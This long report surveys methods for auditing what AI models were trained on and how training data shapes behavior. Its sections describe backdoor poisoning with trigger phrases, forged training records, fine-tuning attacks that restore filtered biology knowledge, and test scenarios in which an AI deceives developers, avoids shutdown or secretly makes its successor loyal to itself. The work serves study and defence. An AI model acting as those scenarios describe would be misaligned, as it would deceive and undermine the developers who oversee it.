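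Marker texts avoid this problem because the owner of the data creates the randomness. Before publishing an article, a newspaper could add a nine-digit number drawn at random. Later, an auditor ranks every number the newspaper could have drawn by the model's loss on it, from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the marker, the published number is equally likely to hold any rank, so the chance that it is among the top *k* of *N* possibilities is at most *k*/*N*, whatever else the developer used. The auditor does not need a reference model or any knowledge of the corpus.

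A developer might notice and delete strings of random digits. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead hides the marker in code by renaming variables. The programmer generates several equivalent versions of each file, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. With false accusations capped at 5%, the test detected more than 90% of the small code collections used in training, compared with about 54% for the best earlier method. It needs the model's raw output scores, which Qu and colleagues suggest a court could order a company to provide. The main limitation of markers is that the owner must plant them before the developer collects the data, so they cannot reveal whether a model trained on virology papers that were already online.

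Verbatim extraction works on older texts. If a short prompt makes the model continue with several exact sentences from a newspaper article, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. That ratio is tiny for a long, distinctive passage but not for a counting sequence. Extraction is the most persuasive evidence available for unmarked text, but it shows only that the model trained on some copy of the passage, which the developer may have taken from another website that quoted the article.

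Comparison with held-out data from the same source is less reliable. An author could compare a published book with unreleased drafts, but the model may predict the published version better simply because it is better written. The model can also learn details of a published book from other texts about it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still predict "Harry Potter" better than an unused name such as "Leo Osborne", because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles.

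The comparison is much sounder if the developer collects the data first and then sets some aside at random. The held-out items were published too, so they have left similar traces in other text. The arXiv test in the November framework used such a split, which the makers of that open dataset had published. A closed developer would have to create a split before training and show that it had not trained on the held-out items, for example with training records like those some verification protocols use.

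### What a negative result is worth

All these methods are better at showing that a developer used particular data than at showing that it did not. Suppose an auditor thinks a document is equally likely to be in the training data or not, and the test with a 3.8% true positive rate does not flag it. The probability that the model trained on it falls only from 50% to about 49%. If a collection test with 80% power finds nothing, the probability falls from 50% to about 17%. This is useful evidence, but it applies only to the collection tested and assumes that the developer used all of it.

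To support a claim that the corpus contains no material on dangerous pathogens, the auditor would also need a copy of every such document to test, and could not test for a protocol they had never seen. Failure to extract a document from the model is also weak evidence that the document was absent from the corpus. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were, and found none that they could realistically extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

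A positive result also does not show what the model can do. After training on a virology paper, a model may predict the paper's wording slightly better but still be unable to help anyone with the procedure the paper describes.

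## Protocols that tie a model to its training data

An auditor who has searched an entire corpus still has to confirm that the developer trained the model on it and on nothing else. Tests of the model's outputs are rarely enough to confirm this. Several research groups have instead designed protocols in which the developer saves evidence during training and an outsider checks it afterwards.

In cryptographers' terms, the developer is the prover, who wants to show that certain data produced certain weights, and the auditor is the verifier, who assumes that the developer may be lying. Most of these protocols use a training record, which contains the data in the order used, the code, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). With a complete record, the verifier can start from any checkpoint and repeat the training up to the next one.

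Many protocols also use a commitment, which fixes data in advance without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as a short fingerprint of a large piece of data. A developer can commit to a corpus by publishing a hash of it before training. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second corpus with the same hash, so the developer cannot swap in a cleaner version once an audit begins. If the developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains, it can later prove that a document belongs to the corpus without showing the others. For a billion documents, such a proof needs about 30 hashes. But a commitment alone does not show that a model was trained on the committed data.

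### Checking checkpoints against the data

Choi and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2023 and proposed a way to check a training record. Their definition allows the verifier to reject an honest record with probability at most δ₁ and to accept a false one with probability at most δ₂, both well below one half. It also requires a protocol to withstand every forgery a developer could feasibly compute, including one that takes more computing power than the original training run.

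Forgery is easy if the developer may choose where training starts and in what order the data come. It could present the finished weights as the random starting point, or design documents that push the weights in a direction it wants. The protocol therefore derives both choices from the data. The developer computes a seed

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*dₐ*) ∘ *r*)

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the documents, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and *r* is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn *s* into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of one document produces a different seed, and with it an unrelated starting point and order. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the first checkpoint matches.

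The developer also leaves the last documents in this order out of training, which gives the verifier a randomly chosen comparison group from the same sources. Auditors who test a closed model from outside usually lack such a group.

To check the later checkpoints, the verifier uses the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

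memorization(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*

If the developer really trained on a segment of the data between two checkpoints, the model's memorization of that segment should jump between them. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorization of each segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, but appeared weaker near the end of training.

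The size of the jump also helps the verifier check whether the developer skipped some of the listed data. Suppose the verifier picks a threshold that 10% of held-out documents fall below. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the segment's documents would fall below the threshold too. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

Finally, the verifier retrains a few segments, choosing any that look suspicious and some others at random. Ordinary hardware does not give exactly the same weights twice, so the verifier accepts a small error, defined as

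error = (distance between the retrained and reported weights) / (average distance that each moved during the segment)

The statistical checks take only about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%). With 18 equal segments, each one that the verifier retrains adds about 5.6%, and retraining them all would take as much compute as the original run.

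Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of false report on their own GPT-2 models:

| False report | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| The record joins the start of one training run to the end of another. | The weights jump abruptly at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data. |
| The developer bridges two sets of weights with invented checkpoints. | The invented checkpoints have not memorized the data that supposedly produced them. |
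| The developer trained on undeclared data in one segment. | The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it gave a different result. |
| The developer skipped some of the data it lists. | Too many of the listed documents show little or no jump in memorization. |

Undeclared data are the hardest to detect, because the verifier cannot measure memorization of documents they do not know about. Retraining can reveal the added data, but only if the verifier picks the right segment of the training run. The researchers concede that the protocol may miss small additions and small direct changes to the weights, and that it cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. They present it as a first proposal and do not prove that it is secure. Missing small additions is a serious gap for a claim such as "the corpus contains no material on dangerous pathogens", because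 a few hundred documents have been enough to plant a behavior in poisoning experiments. Passing the checks supports the claim that the developer trained mostly on the declared corpus, but does little to show that they used no other data.

The protocol requires the complete dataset before training starts, so it does not cover reinforcement learning either. The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights, which few companies would allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible compromise, in which the operator hands over the full record to be partly rerun inside a data center that both sides trust.

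In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to detect undeclared data with software that runs alongside the training program. For every update, it records a hash of the data and compressed summaries of the weights before and after, and it links each signed entry to the previous one. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. The software increased the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. In their tests, it reliably detected undeclared additions that Choi's statistical checks often missed.

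Liu and Sharma spread the added data evenly through training, however, which suits random checks. If a developer altered *k* updates and the software repeated each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of repeating at least one altered update would be

1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

The chance of detecting altered updates reaches 95% when there are about 300 of them and is much lower for a handful. The practical version also runs on the developer's own machines. Its security depends on the developer being unable to copy or alter the program's disguised code, an assumption that an auditor facing a well-funded company might not want to rely on.

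### Exact replay and OPEN-1B

Choi's protocol has to tolerate small differences between retrained and reported weights, so tampering within that tolerance can go undetected. If a replay always gave exactly the same weights, any difference would show that something was wrong. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model whose pre-training anyone can replay exactly. They work at Gensyn, which builds infrastructure for verifiable training, and they have a commercial interest in the method because it relies on the company's proprietary software library.

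Exact replay normally fails on different hardware because of floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

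Training a model involves a huge number of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and another type of processor may split it differently, which can slightly change the rounded result. These differences carry over into every later update. An auditor who reruns the training on another type of processor therefore ends up with slightly different weights, and cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from the hardware or from minor tampering.

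Gensyn's library performs every sum in the same order on every supported machine, even where another order would be faster. It also removes other differences between processors. For example, some processors treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so the library makes all of them do this. Different processors would otherwise draw different random numbers from the same seed, so the library computes each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

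The replay must also use the same text in the same order. In ordinary training, the order often depends on how many GPUs share the work. Gensyn instead arranged the data as a single stream fixed by the seed and the list of files, and cut it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With *R* GPUs, each one takes every *R*th window. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a window but not which windows contribute to a given update.

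To check one training step, an auditor starts with the weights from just before that step. The audit software runs on a single machine, which may be an ordinary computer. It processes each GPU's share of the work in turn, combines the results in the order the original cluster used, updates the weights, and compares the result with the published run.

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens from four public sources. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of active training on 48 GPUs, and Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 810 in all. Repeating the run on one of those GPUs would take more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many independent auditors to check individual steps. Each successful check confirms that one recorded state leads to the next. If every step passes, the auditors will have confirmed the whole run, from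 the starting weights to the finished model. Until they have checked every step, they have only a sample, though anyone who doubts a particular step can check it.

This reproducibility made training about five times slower than with standard optimized software. A company would hardly accept that for a frontier model, but part of the slowdown comes from making results identical on very different machines. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the overhead of repeatable results at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on a fixed set of eight GPUs. An auditor with the same hardware as the developer might therefore be able to replay training exactly with a far more acceptable overhead, although some ways of splitting very large models across GPUs are still hard to make repeatable.

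The audit of OPEN-1B covers only pre-training. Anyone who fine-tuned the model into an assistant would have to keep a new record from that point on. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective replay to fine-tuning done by an outside contractor, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. As in Choi's protocol, the auditor must see the checkpoints and data batches.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

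Gensyn could publish everything, but most companies would want to keep their weights and data secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Trusted hardware can certify a computation faster, but it requires the auditor to trust the company that made the chip.

The developer writes each training step as a very large set of equations and commits to all the numbers in them. The auditor then sends random challenges that a developer with a false number would almost certainly fail. One common technique checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The auditor can usually finish in seconds, but the developer has to do much more work than in ordinary training, because it must account for every intermediate value and generally uses exact whole-number arithmetic,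 which AI chips are not designed for.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved that a model had been trained on a committed dataset over many updates. An auditor could check the proof in about a tenth of a second, however many updates it covered. But the model was an image classifier with only 10 million parameters, and each update took 22 minutes to prove.

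The largest models used so far in a zero-knowledge proof of training have 13 billion parameters. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved a single fine-tuning update on a single example, using a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the slowest model, generating the proof took 249 seconds, generating the commitments took another 554, and checking the proof took less than 4. Xia and colleagues estimate that such proofs take about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 1,000 of these updates would take almost three days, not counting the commitments. This is far short of proving the pre-training of a 13-billion-parameter model.

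*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system that also reached 13 billion parameters, proves a model's test score rather than how it was trained, despite its name. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some test text, then proves what score those weights achieve on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for the largest model, and the proving time does not depend on how long training lasted. An auditor could use the system to test a secret model without worrying that the developer had tuned it to the test. The proof does not show which data the developer used for training.

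Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods of tying a model to its training data would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. They propose that the developer commit to the data, starting weights and model design, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. The auditor would challenge the developer to prove randomly selected steps. A separate device would record traffic between the machines, so that the developer could not invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. They expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and to add a single-digit percentage to training costs. Nobody has yet built the design, and it does not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as several leading models do.

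A proof that a model came from a secret, committed corpus is of little use to an auditor who does not know what the corpus contains. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a system called ZkAudit addresses this in two stages. The developer first proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request further computations on the data or model, with a proof of each answer. These proofs would also fix the main weakness of OpenMined's private searches, since the owner could not secretly run the auditor's query on a cleaned copy.

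### What a verified lineage claim leaves open

If a proof worked perfectly and covered every stage of training, from the random starting weights to the released model, the auditor would have a verified lineage claim. This would resolve some real disputes, such as whether OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a collection of *New York Times* articles.

If people can use a model only through a company's website or programming interface, the auditor would also have to confirm that the company serves the verified weights. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could quietly substitute a smaller or more compressed model. Zero-knowledge proofs can rule this out too, but proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes.

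A verified run can still contain harmful data, as long as the developer declared it. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit can expose a backdoor planted with undisclosed data but does not remove biases from the model. If someone had planted the backdoor in one of the four public sources, every step would replay perfectly, and an auditor would still have to find the planted documents among hundreds of billions of tokens.

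Exact replay reproduces mistakes as well. In an earlier run, a fault in Gensyn's code stopped part of the model from receiving the signals it needed to learn. The team investigated after a measure of training stability began to rise slowly at around 116 billion tokens. An auditor replaying that run with the same code would have got the same faulty result at every step and confirmed that training had gone exactly as declared. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where replaying the logged events can confirm that they happened but not that the resulting behavior is good.

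OPEN-1B also shows that even perfect knowledge of the training data may reveal little about the finished model. Gensyn trained a comparison model with the same design and recipe on the same text in the same order, but used standard software and higher numerical precision. By the end of training, the two models' losses differed by about 0.2, so one gave the correct next token roughly a fifth less probability than the other, on average.

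An auditor who had read every document in OPEN-1B's training data and replayed all 80,957 training steps would still have had to test the model to learn its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. About 8% of the training text was mathematics and science, yet the model solved only 1.5% of the problems. Someone familiar with small models might have guessed that it would do badly, since a similar model from the Allen Institute, trained on ten times as much text, had scored only 3.3%. But that guess would have been based on a test of another model.

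## Experiments in which changing the data changed behavior

To learn how a model would have behaved with different data, researchers train two or more models with the same design, settings and amount of text, vary one part of the data, and give every model the same tests. Reading a corpus or replaying a training run can't reveal this. If the models behave differently, the change in the data is the likely cause. The comparison of two LAION datasets could not support this conclusion, because the datasets differed in size and in many other ways. The better experiments also put all the models through identical post-training and test them again, since the public uses the finished assistant and not the raw text predictor.

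These experiments are expensive. Each main model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, though the models are small by current standards. The team could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds, so large differences between models are much better evidence than small ones, because no one measured how much two models trained on the same data would differ by chance.

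### Removing biology from the training data

EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, tested the kind of filter that developers describe when they announce that they have removed pathogen material. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A looser version used a classifier to review the flagged midtraining documents and kept nearly half of them in the training data.

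The team trained one model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and others on the filtered versions, repeating a little of the remaining text to keep the totals equal. It measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. On that version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

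The lost knowledge was also hard to restore when the researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on the biology documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training. One of those post-training methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid that protection but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

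The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could run it for longer. EleutherAI expects good data to be scarcer than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes what happens when an attacker has the data. For viral proteins, the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.116 lower for a filtered protein model than for an unfiltered one (1 is a perfect match). After the researchers trained the filtered model on the withheld viral data, no measurable gap remained. A filter therefore protects a downloadable model only while the missing data is hard to get.

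The filtered models could also use the missing facts if someone supplied them. EleutherAI's team generated 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. This is strong evidence against a claim that a model "cannot help anyone with dangerous pathogens", because many assistants have a search tool that could find the missing facts. The team points out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no defense withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

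Auditors can also learn from an effect the team predicted wrongly, even though it had specified what the training documents should contain. The researchers expected that adding false biology documents during midtraining would deepen a model's ignorance. Instead, the documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models better at guessing what a correct biology answer looks like.

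Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found that filtering training data holds up better against fine-tuning than trying to erase knowledge after pre-training. They then repeatedly adjusted a model's weights during pre-training to make medical text less likely. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered data. But this method requires samples of the unwanted text, so an auditor who searched everything used in training would find medical papers, even though this model was the hardest to teach medicine.

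A search of the training data can also miss the source of a model's knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data.

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to follow harmful requests. Models that other teams trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. EleutherAI suggests that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that never trains on those documents usually lacks the facts. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without examples. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

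### Adding documents about how AI systems behave

Web text includes much writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive people. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose misaligned actions (those that go against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown).

The researchers used EleutherAI's unfiltered model, with new midtraining, as a baseline and trained other models of the same size. For one model, they removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pre-training data. For others, they kept the web text and added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of it. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either as its developers intend or against their intentions.

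The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbook material, to see whether any effect would spread to questions the documents were not based on. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column covers the 2,671 questions, with the model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

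| Training data | Before post-training | Before post-training, held-back questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |

Adding good examples had a large effect, which also appeared on the held-back questions. The gap between the model trained on them and the unfiltered one narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25 after post-training, so about two-thirds of it remained.

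The effect of the bad examples depended on when the researchers added them. When they added them throughout training, the finished model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. When they added them only in midtraining, the finished model made more. Early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct, but nobody has established this. An auditor who found these documents in a corpus couldn't predict even whether they would increase or reduce misaligned choices without knowing when the model trained on them.

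The kind of document also mattered. Public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI companion worked much less well than documents about high-stakes choices. A model can also behave well on this test without such documents. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2, a similarly sized model from outside the experiment, made misaligned choices 8% of the time.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

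On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as the third model or better. On one of these tests, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on the other set. On tasks such as impossible coding problems that encourage cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

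OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, which it concedes may have been too few. The runs that added them throughout training used 5.5 billion. But Tice and colleagues got large effects from about 500 million tokens added late, so quantity is probably not the whole explanation. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, which leading companies use a great deal, so OpenAI's result is a better guide to what an auditor could infer about a commercial model.

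Later fine-tuning can also change how much the pre-training mix matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods (2026)* used artificial data to vary the share of misaligned answers in pre-training from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned each model on bad answers in one narrow area. As the pre-training share increased, the rate of misaligned answers in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest.

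### Forecasting behavior before training

Training matched models for every dataset would be too slow for most audits, so researchers have tried to forecast behavior from the data alone. Anthropic researchers proposed a method in 2025 that uses persona vectors. Each layer of a model turns the text it is processing into a long list of numbers, its internal state. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty, the researcher collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then takes the difference in means, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* explains:

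persona vector = average state with the trait − average state without it

To screen a training example, the researcher compares the model's state on the example's answer with its state on the answer it would have given. The score is the distance between the two states along the persona vector. A high average score for dishonesty suggests training on the dataset would make the model more dishonest.

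An auditor would need the model's weights from before fine-tuning and some of the data, but not necessarily all of it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which tests similar methods, got much the same forecasts from 1% of the examples as from the full set. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining (2026)* reports that vectors found early in pre-training can still steer a model after post-training.

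According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the original work on persona vectors found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. But measuring that movement requires the fine-tuned model. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict changes in behavior from the data alone. They scored the pairs of better and worse answers used in Olmo 3's post-training against values such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 means identical rankings. But most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, so the method had probably detected one simple shift rather than many separate ones.

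*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* covers more models and datasets and calls its results "somewhat inconclusive", but it did find an advantage to using the model's internal states over analyzing the text alone. When the training data was buggy code, comparing the meaning of the text failed to predict how the model's values would change, while the internal states correlated moderately with the change.

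In a harder test of persona vectors, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more wrong the answers, the higher the data scored for dishonesty and overconfidence, and the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions, so the scores ranked these datasets correctly. The researchers then taught the model 12 false facts in two ways, by instructing it to assert the fact or by describing a world in which the fact was true. The instruction produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two kinds of data received similar scores. The vectors detected that the data were false but did not measure how much harm they would do.

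Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast the model's actual answers. They averaged a model's internal states over a dataset and added a multiple of this average to its states while it answered test questions, without training it. Their datasets looked innocuous but were designed to make a model favor a particular animal, place or politician. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found nothing. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favorite:

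| Favorite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York, which also became less popular after fine-tuning on ordinary data. For pandas, the forecast took less than a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. But the researchers knew which preference to ask about, while an auditor with an innocuous-looking dataset would have no reason to ask about pandas. Every example in these datasets carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect forecasting to be harder with mixed data.

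### Tracing an output to its sources

Data attribution starts from something a model did and estimates which training items caused it. The direct test is to remove an item, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but nobody can do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions (2025)* explains, they calculate how a very small increase in the weight given to one training example would change the model's parameters, and therefore its output. In simplified form, the influence of a document *d* on an output *q* is

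influence ≈ *g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*d*)

Here *g*(*d*) is the gradient, a list of how much the model's loss on the document would change if each weight moved slightly, and *g*(*q*) is the same for the output. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update that helps the model predict the document also makes the output more likely. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the loss curves less. A positive score means the document probably made the output more likely.

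For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. These methods require access to the model's weights, its gradients and every document being scored, so anyone who can only query a commercial model can't use them.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* describes two common ways to check data attribution methods. Researchers can retrain models on random subsets of the data and see whether the attribution scores predict the outputs, or they can plant known supporting examples and see whether the method ranks them first. Retraining is the better test of cause, but it takes a lot of compute, even in research. *Where's the Indirect Evidence? (2026)*, a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining.

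Experiments that test influence scores by changing the data have had mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *Under the Influence (2026)* adds that a document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the output. For example, an unrelated exam paper might score highly for a question about influenza because both are written as test questions.

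Even a correct influence score may not explain the behavior. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives the case of Olmo 3 learning to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-scoring training example favored complying with a request, but the lowest-scoring one favored refusing. Every behavior has a most influential example, and the scores do not explain why the opposing examples did not outweigh it.

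OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute, instead searches trillions of training tokens for matching text. It needs the full corpus but not the model's weights or gradients. Its index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Each search step halves the remaining list, so finding a phrase in 6 trillion tokens takes about 43 steps.

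For each word in a model's answer, the tool finds the longest run of text that starts at that word and also appears in the corpus. It then drops any run contained in a longer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* gives an example about the singer Celine Dion, in which the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

Anyone with the corpus can check that it contains the matching words, but such a match is weak evidence that a particular document caused the answer. The model may have learned about Dion from hundreds of other pages, or put the same common words together by itself. Data can also change a model's behavior without matching its output. The models in the alignment experiment answered with a single letter, and searching the corpus for that letter would not have found the documents that changed their choices.

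Like other exact-match searches, OLMoTrace can also miss edited text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets (2026)* tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than another method did.

### Where the link is strongest

Training data is most strongly linked to behavior when knowledge is missing from it. If a developer removes a specialized body of facts and nothing else supplies them, the model will probably lack those facts. Data can also shift a model's broad tendencies, but the size and even the direction of the shift depend on the rest of the training process. In both cases, researchers had to train and test models to learn how the data affected behavior.

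Some of the most accurate forecasts also start from a test. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers that were unsafe or excessively flattering, then measured how often the same behavior appeared in other subjects. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

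Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches out rates close to 0% and 100%, and researchers estimate *α* and *β* from models they have already tested. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation between models for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate for unsafe answers (typically 67%) than for flattery (typically 94%).

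To use this relationship, an auditor would have to fine-tune a model and measure its behavior in the trained subject. They would also need to know which parts of the model the developer had updated. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the last three layers, unsafe behavior generally spread less than when they changed the first three. Two models fine-tuned on the same medical answers could therefore give bad medical advice equally often but differ in how often they gave dangerous advice about home repairs.

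## Experiments in which the data were a poor guide to behavior

When EleutherAI removed biology from a corpus, the model lost its knowledge of biology, as anyone who read the filter's list of terms could have guessed. In other experiments, a careful reader of the training data would have missed the resulting behavior or predicted the wrong one. The researchers usually had every file they trained on, so fuller access would not have helped.

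### A few hundred documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters to an attack's success. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share, which made large models look hard to attack, because poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens would mean planting hundreds of millions of them.

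The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers do. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

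The attack failed when 100 documents were planted in the training data. With 250, the trigger phrase raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents supplied about one training token in 620,000. Without the trigger phrase, the models wrote normally.

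Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of planted examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

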